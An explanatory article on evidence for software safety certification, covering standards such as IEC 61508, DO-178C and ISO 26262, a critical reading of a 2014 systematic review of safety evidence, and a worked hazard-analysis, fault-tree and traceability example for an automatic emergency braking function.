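# Evidence for the safety certification of software, from conventional code to learned components

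## Safety certification and what counts as evidence

Safety certification is a formal decision by an independent or official body that a system meets stated safety requirements. Aircraft, trains, nuclear plants and medical devices go through some form of it because their failure can kill people or damage the environment. Software does harm only through the machine it controls, so the decision always concerns a system in a particular use, such as a braking controller in a specific car on specific roads. The certificate applies only within a stated range of environments and uses, which engineers call the operating conditions.

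Automatic emergency braking in a car is a simple enough function to show how certification works. A sensor measures the distance to the object ahead and the speed at which the gap is closing. The software divides the distance by the closing speed to get the time left before a collision, and brakes when that time drops below a threshold. If the threshold were 1.5 seconds, a car closing at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) on a parked van 20 metres ahead would have 1.3 seconds left, so the software would brake. At 30 metres, the car would have 2 seconds left, so the software would not brake yet. In the conventional version of this function, programmers write the whole rule as code. In newer versions, a neural network detects pedestrians, which it learns to do by training on images.

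A hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to an accident. The braking function has at least two hazards. It can fail to brake when a pedestrian is in the way, and it can brake hard on a motorway when the road ahead is clear and a lorry is close behind. Reducing one can increase the other. A longer threshold gives the car more room to stop, but it also makes the software brake in more situations where the driver was about to steer clear.

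### Supplier, assessor and authority

The supplier builds the system and provides the evidence, and an assessor examines that evidence. In civil aviation, the assessor works under an authority, which is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe. For *Design Dimensions for Software Certification*, Ferreira, Kästner and colleagues (2019) interviewed 18 people who work with either the aviation software standard or Common Criteria, a computer-security standard. According to the paper, the aviation authority accredits and oversees evaluators, who check the software at four stages of its development.

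Assessors have leverage because they can refuse certification. One aviation evaluator told the researchers, "unless you provide the evidence, you won't get the certification." Even so, some aerospace suppliers show their source code only in small samples, or only on their own premises, to protect their intellectual property.

Assessors also need some independence from the people they assess. Common Criteria lets vendors choose their own testing laboratory, and critics cited by Ferreira and colleagues say that vendors may then look for a lenient one. The European railway software standard, EN 50716, requires that different people implement, test and verify the software, that the validator have a separate reporting line, and that the assessor come from a different organisational unit.

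### Evidence gives confidence, and seldom proof

Nair, de la Vara and colleagues (2014), in *An extended systematic literature review on provision of evidence for safety certification*, analysed 218 published studies and sorted the evidence in them into 49 types. They define safety evidence as "information or artefacts that contribute to developing confidence" in a system's safe operation and to showing that it fulfils one or more safety standards. An artefact here is any document, record, model, code or test result that people produce while developing or operating the system. Safety evidence in this sense includes staff competence as well as test results and specifications.

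The definition combines compliance and safety, but a system can have one without the other. A supplier may satisfy every clause of a standard and still deliver a dangerous system if the standard overlooks the relevant danger, while a safe system may lack the records that a standard demands.

Evidence can give confidence in a safety claim, but for any system of realistic size, Nair and colleagues say, one can seldom argue that it proves the claim. Tests of the braking function cover only a few of the practically endless combinations of distance, speed, road surface and sensor error. A mathematical proof can establish that the code brakes in every case where the calculated time falls below 1.5 seconds, but not that 1.5 seconds is enough on ice or that the radar measured the distance correctly.

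Errors of that second sort, in what the software was meant to do, are common. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes standards for electrical equipment, reproduces a British study of 34 control-system incidents in its overview of functional safety (IEC (2022)). The study traced 44% of the incidents to the specification and 15% to design and implementation. The rest arose during installation, operation, maintenance or later changes. The sample is small and comes from industrial plants and machinery, so the percentages will not apply to cars. Checking code against the faulty specifications would still have missed the largest group of errors.

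### Product evidence and process evidence

Product evidence covers the system's hazards, requirements, code and test results, such as a log of 200 track runs in which a car stopped short of a dummy. Process evidence covers who built the system and how. It includes the development plan, the review records, the testers' qualifications and the procedure for changing code, as well as any record that the testers ran the same software version that the factory will install.

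Product evidence depends on evidence about the process, because an assessor can learn very little from the track log if nobody can say which version the testers used. In *Explicate ’78*, the NASA researchers Holloway and Graydon (2018) worked out this relation for the aviation software standard, DO-178C. They reconstructed the reasoning that the standard leaves implicit, and found a mixture of objectives about the final software, about intermediate products such as requirements, and about the development process. With few exceptions, these objectives fell into two sets of arguments. One set supports the claim that the software does its job at an acceptable level of safety. The other gives grounds for trusting that support, through planning, quality assurance and version control.

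It is less clear how much weight process evidence deserves, because careful people following a good plan can still build the wrong thing. Ferreira and colleagues quote an expert who calls belief in the effectiveness of DO-178C and similar standards "superstition, not science or engineering". This criticism is partly justified, because Holloway and Graydon looked in DO-178C and its companion document for reasons why meeting particular objectives should be sufficient, and in many instances found none. It is still too harsh, because DO-178C also requires tests of the finished code on the target computer.

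### Prescribed activities and goals to argue for

Some standards prescribe the steps a supplier must follow, and the assessor checks that the supplier followed them. Both know in advance what to expect, but the list has no place for new techniques, and suppliers can end up completing the steps without considering whether they make the system safe. Other standards set a goal and leave the supplier to argue that the system meets it, usually in a safety case, which is a structured argument supported by evidence. This gives the supplier more freedom but makes the assessor's job harder, because assessing an argument takes more judgment than checking a list of steps.

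Most standards mix the approaches. DO-178C fixes the objectives, but Holloway and Graydon point out that the activities it describes for reaching them are only suggestions. A supplier may use others if the authority approves them.

Four standards or families of standards dominate the field for conventional software, meaning software whose behaviour people write as program code.

**IEC 61508** is the general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems, from emergency shut-down valves to crane load indicators. It divides a system's life cycle into 16 phases and recommends techniques for each. Other industries have derived their own standards from it. The second edition, published in 2010, is still in force. Voting on Part 1 of the third edition closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected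 publication date. The new Part 1 has more detailed requirements on people's competence and adds levels of independence for people who do assurance work, so suppliers will have to produce more process evidence.

**DO-178C** covers software on board aircraft. Two industry bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, completed it in 2011 as a modest update of a 1992 text, and regulators recognised it in 2013. A separate safety process for the whole aircraft must first establish which software failures matter and how much, because DO-178C contains no hazard analysis.

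**ISO 26262** adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles and would apply to the braking function's electronics and software. It requires the manufacturer to analyse hazards at the vehicle level before deciding how strictly to treat any piece of software. The car industry came late to formal certification. In 2014, Nair and colleagues still gave it as an example of a sector without stringent requirements.

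**The railway standards** come from CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards. EN 50126 covers the life cycle of a railway system, and EN 50129 covers the safety of signalling electronics. EN 50716, which replaced EN 50128 in 2023, covers software and lists 32 documents for the supplier to write.

Their authors had hand-written code in mind, and separate standards for learned components came later.

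### Integrity levels

No supplier could afford to provide as much evidence for the cabin entertainment system as for the flight controls. Standards therefore grade software by how bad a failure would be. The grade, called an integrity level, determines how much evidence the supplier must provide.

IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest. A SIL belongs to a safety function, not to a piece of equipment. The IEC's overview gives the example of a valve that must open within 2 seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar. The hazard analysis determines what the valve has to do, and the risk assessment determines how reliably it has to do it, in this case to SIL 2. Each level corresponds to a band of failure rates:

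| Level | Low demand: average probability of failure when called on | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10,000 to 100,000 |

"Low demand" means that the function is needed no more than once a year. The risk reduction factor is one divided by the probability of failure on demand. If a machine without protection would kill someone about once in 10 years, a safety function with a factor of 80, which is in the SIL 1 band, reduces that to about once in 800 years. The hourly column follows from the low-demand column because a year has roughly 10⁴ hours. A function that faces one demand a year and fails one time in ten therefore has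 about 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. At SIL 3, the rate must stay below one dangerous failure in 10⁷ hours, or about 1,140 years of continuous running.

These numbers suit hardware better than software. Relays wear out at random, and engineers can estimate how often. A programming error causes systematic failures, because it is present from the first day and has the same effect whenever the same conditions recur, in every car that runs the code. DO-178C offers no guidance on predicting software reliability from development data, on the ground that the available methods did not give trustworthy results. For software, a SIL therefore mainly specifies how rigorous the supplier must be. Higher levels require the supplier to use and document more demanding techniques.

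DO-178C drops failure rates for software altogether and counts objectives. The aircraft's safety assessment assigns each piece of software a design assurance level from A to E according to the worst effect of its misbehaviour. *DesCert* (2022) sets out the categories of effect, and *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) gives the number of objectives at each level:

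| Level | Worst effect of misbehaviour | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: prevents continued safe flight and landing | 71 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or possibly fatal injuries to a few occupants | 69 |
| C | Major: discomfort, possibly injuries | 62 |
| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 |

The biggest change between levels is from D to C. At level D, the reasoning that Holloway and Graydon reconstructed goes directly from high-level requirements to executable code. At level C, the supplier must also account for the low-level requirements and the software architecture in between. Levels A and B have almost the same number of objectives, but they differ in more than number, because the stricter levels also require people other than the developers to verify more of the objectives.

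ISO 26262 uses automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) from A to D. D is the strictest, the reverse of the order used in aviation. The level depends on how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises, and whether the driver could still avoid the accident. The two hazards of the braking function may get different levels, because a driver can press the pedal when the software fails to brake but has little chance to react when the car brakes by itself at motorway speed.

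### The cost of misreading what a standard asks for

Safety standards are long and leave room for interpretation. They require adequate evidence without specifying what is adequate in a given case, often deliberately, so that they can apply to many kinds of system. Nair and colleagues identify two problems that arise when the supplier and assessor interpret the requirements differently.

If the supplier fails to record something during development that the assessor later needs, rebuilding that evidence is expensive and laborious. Suppose an engineer raises the braking threshold from 1.2 to 1.5 seconds after a week on the test track, and nobody writes down why. When the assessor asks a year later, the engineer has left, and the team has to repeat the trials to justify a number that was probably right.

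The assessor also cannot plan the work without knowing what evidence will arrive. An assessor who expects a hazard analysis and test logs but receives thousands of pages of simulation output may not have the right specialists or enough time. Unless the assessor and the developer have agreed on the evidence beforehand, the assessor may struggle to become confident in the system even if it is safe.

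## The 2014 systematic review of safety evidence

To agree on the evidence beforehand, a supplier and an assessor have to know what can count as evidence. Each standard specifies this for its own industry and in its own vocabulary. Nair and colleagues looked for a general account in the research literature as part of OPENCOSS, a European research project on certification in the railway, aviation and car industries. They began designing the review in October 2011.

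The 2014 review is a systematic literature review, which surveys published studies, called primary studies, using a documented, repeatable procedure for finding and selecting them. Readers can see the search terms and inclusion rules, rerun the search and object to a particular rule, whereas in an ordinary survey they have to trust the author's choice of what to read. Selection still requires judgment, because somebody has to read each abstract and decide whether the paper fits.

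Nair and colleagues asked five questions:

1. What information counts as evidence of compliance with safety standards?
2. What techniques do people use to structure it?
3. What techniques do they use to assess whether it is adequate?
4. Which challenges and needs have researchers worked on?
5. What do different industries have in common on all these points?

### The search

A publication had to contain at least one term from each of three groups, anywhere in its title, abstract, keywords or text:

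- a term for the kind of system: "critical software", "critical system", "critical equipment", "critical application", "embedded system" or "embedded software"
- a term for safety work: "safety" followed by "certification", "evaluation", "assurance", "assessment", "qualification", "analysis", "standard" or "requirement"
- a term for evidence: "evidence", "safety case", "safety argument", "assurance case" or "dependability case"

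The search would find a paper that presents a safety case for a car's embedded software and mentions a safety standard, but it would find a paper on test records for the same software only if that paper used the word "evidence" or one of the four phrases about cases and arguments.

The reviewers ran this search on the ACM, IEEE, Springer, Elsevier and Wiley databases. They also manually searched ten workshops, conferences and journals where their pilot searches had repeatedly found relevant papers, and added papers that they or their colleagues knew of. Later they repeated the search on Google Scholar.

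The review included only peer-reviewed publications in English, which ruled out grey literature (technical reports, working papers, project deliverables and PhD theses). It also excluded books, tutorials and posters, papers on systems without computers, and papers that explained a general analysis technique without connecting it to evidence for certification.

### From 4,963 results to 218 studies

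The five databases produced 2,200 results. Nair, then a PhD candidate, read the abstracts and kept 151, and the manual search added 65, for a total of 216. After the full texts were read, 56 were rejected because they contained no information about evidence. De la Vara then checked about a tenth of the original results and all 56 rejected papers. After discussion, the team restored eight studies, removed four duplicates and added seven papers they already knew of, which brought the total to 171. A 2013 conference paper by the same four authors, *Classification, Structuring, and Assessment of Evidence For Safety*, gives the results for these 171 studies.

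The reviewers then searched Google Scholar to check those results. They examined 2,763 of the 5,430 hits and discarded grey literature and anything from the publishers they had already searched, which left 97 papers. Reading the abstracts reduced these to 49, and reading the full texts reduced them to 39. The reviewers added a few papers they already knew, so this second round contributed 47 studies and brought the total to 218.

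### The 49 types of evidence

The reviewers extracted from each study every document, tool or technique that its authors treated as evidence. They sorted these items into categories over several rounds, with comments from experts in safety and certification. This produced 49 types of evidence, each mentioned in at least two studies. A glossary defines the types and lists the techniques that belong to each. For example, fault injection, in which testers deliberately cause faults to see how the system reacts, is listed under robustness testing results.

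The taxonomy first divides evidence into information about the process and information about the product. The conference paper has a readable drawing of the branches below that, and the 49 types of 2014 fit into it as follows:

| Side | Branch | Types | Example for the braking function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Initial description of the system | 1 | A document that sets the scope of the function |
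| Process | Plans | 9 | The procedure for changing the braking threshold |
| Process | Records of work done | 1 | Minutes of a safety meeting |
| Process | Tools, reused components and people | 5 | The fault log of a radar unit from an earlier car |
| Product | Safety analysis results | 5 | A list of causes of braking on a clear road |
| Product | Specifications | 6 | The requirement to brake below 1.5 seconds |
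| Product | Code | 2 | The source code of the braking rule |
| Product | Verification and validation results | 19 | The log of runs on the test track |
| Product | Service history of the system | 1 | Failure records from cars already on the road |

Verification and validation results make up the largest branch, with 19 types of evidence. Thirteen are kinds of test result, and the other six are simulation results, automated code analysis, two forms of mathematical verification, inspections and reviews.

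No single standard or system needs all 49 types, and the supplier has to agree on the selection with the assessor. The taxonomy also leaves out the relations between types. Test results, for instance, have to refer to requirements, but the tree does not link the two. A supplier could have an item of every type and still lack traceability, the recorded links from each hazard to requirements, design, code and tests, and back. The taxonomy lists traceability as a separate type under specifications, although its purpose is to connect the other types.

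### What the studies mention most

Nair and colleagues counted how many of the 218 studies mention each type. These are the two ends of their list:

| Type of evidence | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard causes | 111 | 51% |
| Risk analysis results | 111 | 51% |
| Hazards | 93 | 43% |
| Accidents that hazards could lead to | 75 | 34% |
| Requirements specification | 52 | 24% |
| Measures against hazards | 51 | 23% |
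| Design specification | 43 | 20% |
| … | | |
| Normal range testing results | 5 | 2% |
| Project risk management plan | 5 | 2% |
| Non-operational testing results | 3 | 1% |
| Object code | 3 | 1% |
| System testing results | 3 | 1% |
| Communication plan | 2 | 1% |

Normal range testing checks the system under ordinary conditions, and non-operational testing takes place in a replica of the real environment. Object code is the machine instructions that a compiler produces from source code.

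Researchers care about testing as well as hazards, but the taxonomy spreads test results over 13 types. Together these have 187 mentions, counting a study once for every type it names. Structural coverage, a measure of how much of the code's structure the tests have exercised, has 36 of them, and unit tests have 24. System testing is near the bottom partly because studies that describe tests usually describe a more specific kind.

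At the top of the table the effect goes the other way, because one technique can supply several types of evidence about hazards. The glossary lists fault tree analysis, which traces an unwanted event back to the combinations of failures that could produce it, under both hazard causes and risk analysis results. It lists a method called failure mode, effects and criticality analysis under all five types in the safety analysis branch. If the reviewers credited a mention of such a method to every type it can supply, one sentence in a paper could have raised five counts. That may partly explain why the two leading types have the same number of studies.

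Even perfect counts would measure only what academics write about. Nair and colleagues say that the number of studies on a technique does not show how useful it is in practice. They suggest that either researchers have neglected the rare evidence types or practitioners have no recurring trouble with them, but their data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Practice does seem to differ from the literature. *Managing Security Evidence in Safety-Critical Organizations* (2024) reports that a later study found organisations mostly used verification and validation artefacts, requirements specifications and design specifications.

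### Eight industries compared

The reviewers also compared eight domains: aerospace, aviation, automotive, medical, maritime and offshore energy, nuclear, railway, and robotics. They found nine types of evidence in all of them:

- hazards
- hazard causes
- measures against hazards
- risk analysis results
- requirements specifications
- traceability
- review results
- unit testing results
- the competence of the staff who develop and check the system

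The list is plausible as a common core. An engineer who moves from railways to medical devices would recognise the need for hazard analysis, a specification, links between the two, some checks, and competent staff.

However, a single study was enough to credit a type of evidence to a domain, and robotics had only one study, which covered 20 of the 49 types. Leaving robotics out would change little, since only one more type, records of the work done, would then be common to every domain. The larger problem is that the number of types found in a domain depends on how many papers there are about it. Aviation has 55 studies and 90% of the types. Maritime and offshore energy has 43% of the types, but that does not mean that ships need half as much evidence as aircraft. Nair and colleagues also point out that aviation generally has stricter requirements, so some of its evidence may be unnecessary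 elsewhere. The table of domains does not show how much of the difference comes from stricter requirements and how much from the number of papers.

Studies that covered several domains, or did not specify one, had no part in this comparison.

### The challenges researchers worked on

Nair and colleagues sorted the problems that the studies address into nine categories, and a study can be in more than one. The last column shows the counts from the 171 studies in the conference paper.

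| Challenge | 218 studies | 171 studies |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying what the evidence must contain | 60 | 53 |
| Constructing safety cases | 57 | 46 |
| Capturing how credible or relevant a piece of evidence is | 31 | 26 |
| Better development processes and evidence of following them | 30 | 21 |
| Ambiguities in standards | 25 | 14 |
| Systems made of existing components | 17 | 14 |
| Arguing how evidence supports a claim | 9 | 7 |
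| Novel technologies | 7 | 6 |
| First certification, or recertification, of systems already in use | 7 | – |

The taxonomy was meant to help with the most common problem, which includes disputes over the right balance between process and product evidence and difficulty finding evidence for systems that run on modern processors. The number of studies that deal with ambiguity in standards grew fastest between the two versions, from 14 to 25. If the reviewers did not reclassify the older studies, 11 of the 47 new ones deal with this problem.

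The category of systems already in use covers the "proven in use" principle, under which a supplier uses a system's past operation to show that it meets a standard. If regulators tighten the rules or the system changes too much, the supplier loses that option and must find other evidence for a product that may be decades old.

Only seven studies concern novel technologies, all from the last ten years of the period. Their subjects include adaptive systems, which change their own functions while running. An assessor cannot examine a function before it exists, so the computer scientist John Rushby proposed monitoring such systems in operation, with part of the certification taking place at run time. Very little research had addressed this problem by 2012.

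### How good the underlying studies are

The reviewers graded each study by how specific its evidence was. In 35% of the studies, the evidence was only generic, such as "test results" with no reference to any industry, standard or system. Only 14% gave evidence for a particular type of system or for an actual system, such as the software of a specific pacemaker. The reviewers considered these studies the most useful because they are the most likely to contain practical advice.

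The review also recorded whether anyone had tried out each study's ideas in a realistic setting. It counted use in a real project, data from a finished project, or a survey of practitioners' opinions as validation. Even by this broad criterion, 72% of the studies had no validation. Use in a live project validated 15%, data from finished projects about 11%, and surveys 2%. None reported a controlled experiment.

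The validation figure is the most important finding of the review because it limits what the other results can mean. For most of the 218 studies, an entry in the taxonomy records only that a researcher regarded something as evidence, not that an assessor accepted it or that systems with that evidence had fewer accidents. The evidence types have more support than the validation figure suggests, since each type except the communication plan is mentioned in at least one validated study. But a mention in a validated study does not test whether that type of evidence works.

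Across 53 studies, the reviewers also found 39 software tools for handling evidence, but only about half of the tools appeared in a paper with any validation.

### Weak points in the method

The search terms favour studies built around arguments. Four of the five terms for evidence name a safety case or something close to it, and none similarly name checklists, test reports or compliance records. Nair and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but reply that many argument-based papers deal with compliance without using the word "evidence", so a search without the safety-case terms would have missed relevant work. They also say they included a paper on arguments only if it contributed something about safety evidence.

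The reply justifies including the argument-based papers, but the imbalance remains, because the search missed papers of other kinds that avoid the word "evidence", and strict selection afterwards could not recover them. This matters most for percentages, such as the 92% of papers on structuring evidence that use argumentation, a figure to which the search terms must have contributed. The list of evidence types is less affected, since a type needed only two studies to be included.

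A similar bias may affect the frequency table, where evidence types from safety analysis and requirements rank highest. The search terms included "safety analysis" and "safety requirement" but not "safety testing". The effect is probably smaller, because the search covered full texts and most papers on safety-critical software mention a safety standard or requirement.

The case for excluding grey literature is weaker. The reviewers concede that including it might have made industry more prominent, but argue that it would have made little or no difference because their second search, on Google Scholar, found no new type of evidence, technique or challenge. But they removed grey literature from those results too and kept only peer-reviewed papers, so the search cannot show what technical reports or project documents would have added. A

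 better argument comes from a survey of OPENCOSS's aviation, railway and automotive partners about their certification documents, which found no type missing from the taxonomy. This offers some reassurance about industry, although the companies surveyed were in the same project.

The Google Scholar search is more convincing as a check on the peer-reviewed literature. Hazard causes appear in 88 of the first 171 studies and, if the older classifications stayed the same, in 23 of the 47 new ones, about half of each set. The share of studies without validation rose from 70% to 72%. Because the search used the same terms, the new studies could confirm the pattern but not reveal anything those terms systematically missed.

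Several totals do not agree in the proof that circulated in March 2014, and the printed article may have corrected some of them:

- The abstract gives 4,963 studies examined and the introduction 4,873. The first figure is right, because 2,200 and 2,763 add up to it, and Nair and colleagues kept it in the published abstract.
- The number of papers on structuring evidence is 117 in one sentence and 107 in the next.
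- The text says that seven papers from the reviewers' own knowledge joined in the second round, but the table has eight, which is the number needed to reach 218.
- The comparison of industries refers to eight categories of challenge, while the list and its table have nine.

None of these slips changes a conclusion. The ninth challenge, certification of systems already in use, is a little harder to account for. It is missing from the conference paper, yet the reviewers say that the second search revealed no new challenges. They may have separated it out from studies they already had, but they do not explain the addition.

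### The 2013 version and later work

The conference paper covers fewer studies than the 2014 review and does not compare industries, so it has only four research questions. In 2013, Nair and colleagues defined evidence only by its contribution to confidence in a system's safe operation. They added compliance with standards to the definition in 2014. The conference paper's diagram of the taxonomy includes a quality assurance plan, which would make 50 types of evidence, although its text already gives the total as 49. The 2014 table omits that plan.

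The 2014 review is an update. *When to Update Systematic Literature Reviews in Software Engineering* (Mendes, Wohlin and colleagues, 2020) questioned whether it had been necessary. The paper assessed 20 updated reviews using a decision framework developed by experts in medical reviews, under which an update is worthwhile only if the topic is still current, people use the original review, and its methods were sound. The safety evidence review did not meet the criterion for use because the 2013 paper had 25 citations, or 4.17 a year, below the cut-off of 6.82.

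This verdict deserves little weight. Mendes and colleagues took the cut-off from an average of 6.82 citations per paper but applied it to citations per year, which is a much harder test. The conference paper also had barely a year before a fuller version replaced it, and Mendes and colleagues accept that such short gaps may explain low citation rates. They judged the review's methods valid and agreed that the update had changed its findings.

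Their work is more useful for showing what happened after the 2014 review. They kept only the newest update of any review they found, and for safety evidence that was still the one from 2014. Nobody seems to have updated or replicated its catalogue since. Later papers have cited it but covered neighbouring subjects. *Security Assurance Cases* (2020) is a systematic review about security that treats it as related work. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021) is a systematic review with its own categories, such as robustness and explainability, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts evidence into seven new categories.

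The catalogue therefore describes research published between 1990 and 2012, and its aviation examples refer to DO-178B, the predecessor of the current standard. Its age matters little for conventional software, because suppliers still analyse hazards, write requirements and run tests, and a new edition of a standard mostly changes how much of each they must do. It is a more serious limitation for the pedestrian detector in the newer braking function, because the 49 types of evidence do not include training data.

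## Evidence from hazard analysis, requirements and design

Engineers produce the first evidence for the hand-written braking function before the program exists. They write down what could go wrong, what the function must therefore do, and how they intend to build it. Hard braking with nothing ahead, one of the function's two hazards, illustrates how each document leads to the next.

### Identifying the hazard

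Many engineers look for hazards with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). They list everything the system does and apply a fixed set of guidewords to each function, which makes them consider deviations that might not otherwise occur to them. Becker, Arthur and Brewer (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System*, did this for the US road safety agency, using seven guidewords. For the rule "brake when a collision is less than 1.5 seconds away", the same guidewords could give:

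| Guideword | Malfunction |
|---|---|
| Loss of function | Does not brake for a parked van |
| More than intended | Brakes harder than necessary |
| Less than intended | Brakes too gently to stop in time |
| Intermittent or wrong timing | Brakes too late, or in bursts |
| Incorrect direction | Releases the brakes when it should apply them |
| Not requested | Brakes with nothing ahead |
| Locked function | Keeps braking after the van has driven off |

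The engineers then work out what each malfunction would do to the whole car. Becker and colleagues derived 171 malfunctions from 23 functions of an ordinary brake system, and 159 of them could lead to a hazard. This step produces a worksheet with a line for each malfunction and an entry in a hazard log. Here the entry for braking with nothing ahead is H-2.

Becker and colleagues also used systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which treats the system as a controller and is used to identify when each of its commands would be dangerous. This can happen even if every part works, for example when two systems send the brakes conflicting requests. The STPA had a separate entry for that case. The HAZOP included a case that the STPA had missed, in which a car rolls the wrong way when its hill-holding function fails. Both methods are still current in the car industry, and a volume from the German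 carmakers' association covers them alongside fault trees (VDA, 2025).

### Rating the hazard

An ASIL depends on grades for severity (S1 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4) and controllability (C1 to C3). ISO 26262 combines the grades in a table, but adding the three numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. If the car brakes hard on a motorway, a lorry behind could kill the occupants (S3), and the driver can do little about it (C3). Motorway driving is common (E4). The total is 10, so H-2 is an ASIL D hazard. Becker and colleagues also assigned ASIL D to unintended deceleration.

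The level is easy to calculate from the ratings, but the ratings are judgments. Two of the analysts on that project disagreed about unintended acceleration in the same driving situation. One chose C2 and the other C3, which changes the level by one. Sini and Violante (2020), in *A simulation-based methodology for aiding advanced driver assistance systems hazard analysis*, say that such analyses rest mainly on brainstorming, depend heavily on the engineers' experience and are hard to repeat. They propose simulating the malfunctions to make the ratings more objective. Until that is normal practice, an assessor needs the reasons behind each rating as well as the final level.

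The rating leads to the safety goal that the function must not brake hard when the road ahead is clear. The goal needs a numerical threshold for "hard", and Becker and colleagues mention that some manufacturers use 2 metres per second squared.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts. For each one, engineers list the ways it can fail, the possible causes and the effect on the whole system. Three lines for H-2 might be:

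| Part | Failure mode | Possible cause | Effect on the car | Existing protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Reports an object 10 metres ahead when there is none | Faulty signal processor | Hard braking | None |
| Controller | Requests full braking whatever the inputs | Memory fault | Hard braking | A second processor monitors the first |
| Brake valve | Applies pressure without a request | Internal short circuit | Hard braking | None |

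A complete FMEA also rates how likely each cause is and how likely the supplier is to detect it. Becker and colleagues left those ratings out because they had no specific design to work from. They found 86 failure modes and 195 potential faults.

The table shows that a radar fault alone can cause the hazard. But FMEA normally considers one failure at a time, so it is a poor way to find dangerous combinations of failures.

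### Fault tree analysis

A fault tree works in the other direction, down from the hazard, and joins the possible failures with gates. The event above an OR gate occurs if any one of the inputs occurs, and the event above an AND gate occurs only if all of them do. If the failures are independent and rare, engineers add the probabilities under an OR gate and multiply them under an AND gate.

Suppose the engineers respond to the FMEA by adding a laser sensor, and the software brakes only when both sensors report an obstacle. The tree below uses invented probabilities for a one-hour drive. It assumes the car tests its parts at every start, so no fault carries over from the previous trip.

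```
Hard braking on a clear road (OR)
├─ Both sensors report a false obstacle (AND)
│  ├─ Radar fault                      10⁻⁵
│  └─ Laser fault                      2 × 10⁻⁵
├─ Controller requests braking in error (AND)
│  ├─ Controller fault                 10⁻⁶
│  └─ Monitor fails to block it        10⁻³
└─ Brake valve applies pressure        5 × 10⁻⁹
```

The calculation takes three steps:

- Sensors: 10⁻⁵ × 2 × 10⁻⁵ = 2 × 10⁻¹⁰
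- Controller: 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹
- Hazard: 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ + 10⁻⁹ + 5 × 10⁻⁹ = 6.2 × 10⁻⁹

ISO 26262's target for random hardware failures at ASIL D is less than 10⁻⁸ per hour, which this design meets. With the radar alone, the first branch would be 10⁻⁵, a thousand times the target. The tree also shows that the valve is the next part to work on, because the valve now accounts for about 80% of the total and can cause the hazard by itself.

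The result depends heavily on the sensors failing independently. If 1% of radar faults came from a power supply that also disrupted the laser, the sensors would fail together with a probability of 10⁻⁷. The total would rise to about 1.06 × 10⁻⁷, more than ten times the target. Becker and colleagues therefore require the supplier to check duplicated parts for common causes of failure, including shared power supplies and communication paths.

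The calculation omits two causes of H-2. The first is programming errors, which engineers can put in the tree but cannot quantify because they have no meaningful failure rate. The second is a fault-free radar mistaking a metal bridge for an obstacle. Bridges could cause far more false braking than all the faults in the tree. ISO 26262 deals with hazards from malfunctions, while a separate standard, ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), covers hazards from the inadequate specification or performance of a working system.

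The second sensor also makes the other hazard, failure to brake, more likely, since either sensor can now prevent braking. If the sensors missed real obstacles at the same rates as they reported false ones, the probability of failing to brake would rise from 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁵. The engineers therefore have to repeat the hazard analysis after adding a safety measure.

### From a safety measure to code

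The decision to use two sensors now has to reach the program. Each step leaves its own artefact:

| Step | Artefact | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Safety goal | SG-2 | The function must not brake hard when the road ahead is clear. |
| System requirement | SYS-14 | The car shall brake hard automatically only when two independent sensors report an obstacle. |
| Software requirement | SW-31 | The software shall request full braking only if the time to collision is below 1.5 seconds and the two measured distances have agreed within 2 metres for three consecutive readings. |
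| Design element | D-9 | A module receives both distances every 20 milliseconds and counts consecutive agreements. |
| Code | brake.c, lines 210–211 | See below |

```
agree = (fabs(radar_m - laser_m) <= 2.0) ? min(agree + 1, 3) : 0;
if (ttc_s < 1.5 && agree == 3) request_full_braking();
```

The code specifies three readings and a 2-metre tolerance, but the reasons for choosing those numbers can be found only in the documents. Three readings take up to 60 milliseconds, during which a car at 15 metres per second travels 0.9 metres. If the tolerance is too strict, the sensors may disagree about a real pedestrian and the car will not brake.

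The first line also stops the counter at 3, a limit that isn't in any requirement. The programmer added it because a signed 16-bit counter would otherwise overflow after about 11 minutes of agreement. DO-178C calls such a requirement "derived", meaning that it comes from the development work rather than from a higher-level requirement. The supplier must send it to the people responsible for the safety assessment in case it creates a new hazard, which this one does not.

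### Traceability in both directions

A traceability record connects all these artefacts. The row for this hazard might be:

| Hazard | Goal | System requirement | Software requirement | Design | Code | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-2 | SG-2 | SYS-14 | SW-31 | D-9 | brake.c, 210–211 | T-88, T-89 |

The assessor can read the record from left to right to check that the supplier has dealt with every hazard. If a requirement has no code linked to it, a safety measure is unfinished. Reading from right to left shows whether everything in the program has a reason to be there. The record also helps with changes. If an engineer wants to relax the 2-metre tolerance, the links show which tests the team must repeat and which hazard the tolerance was meant to control.

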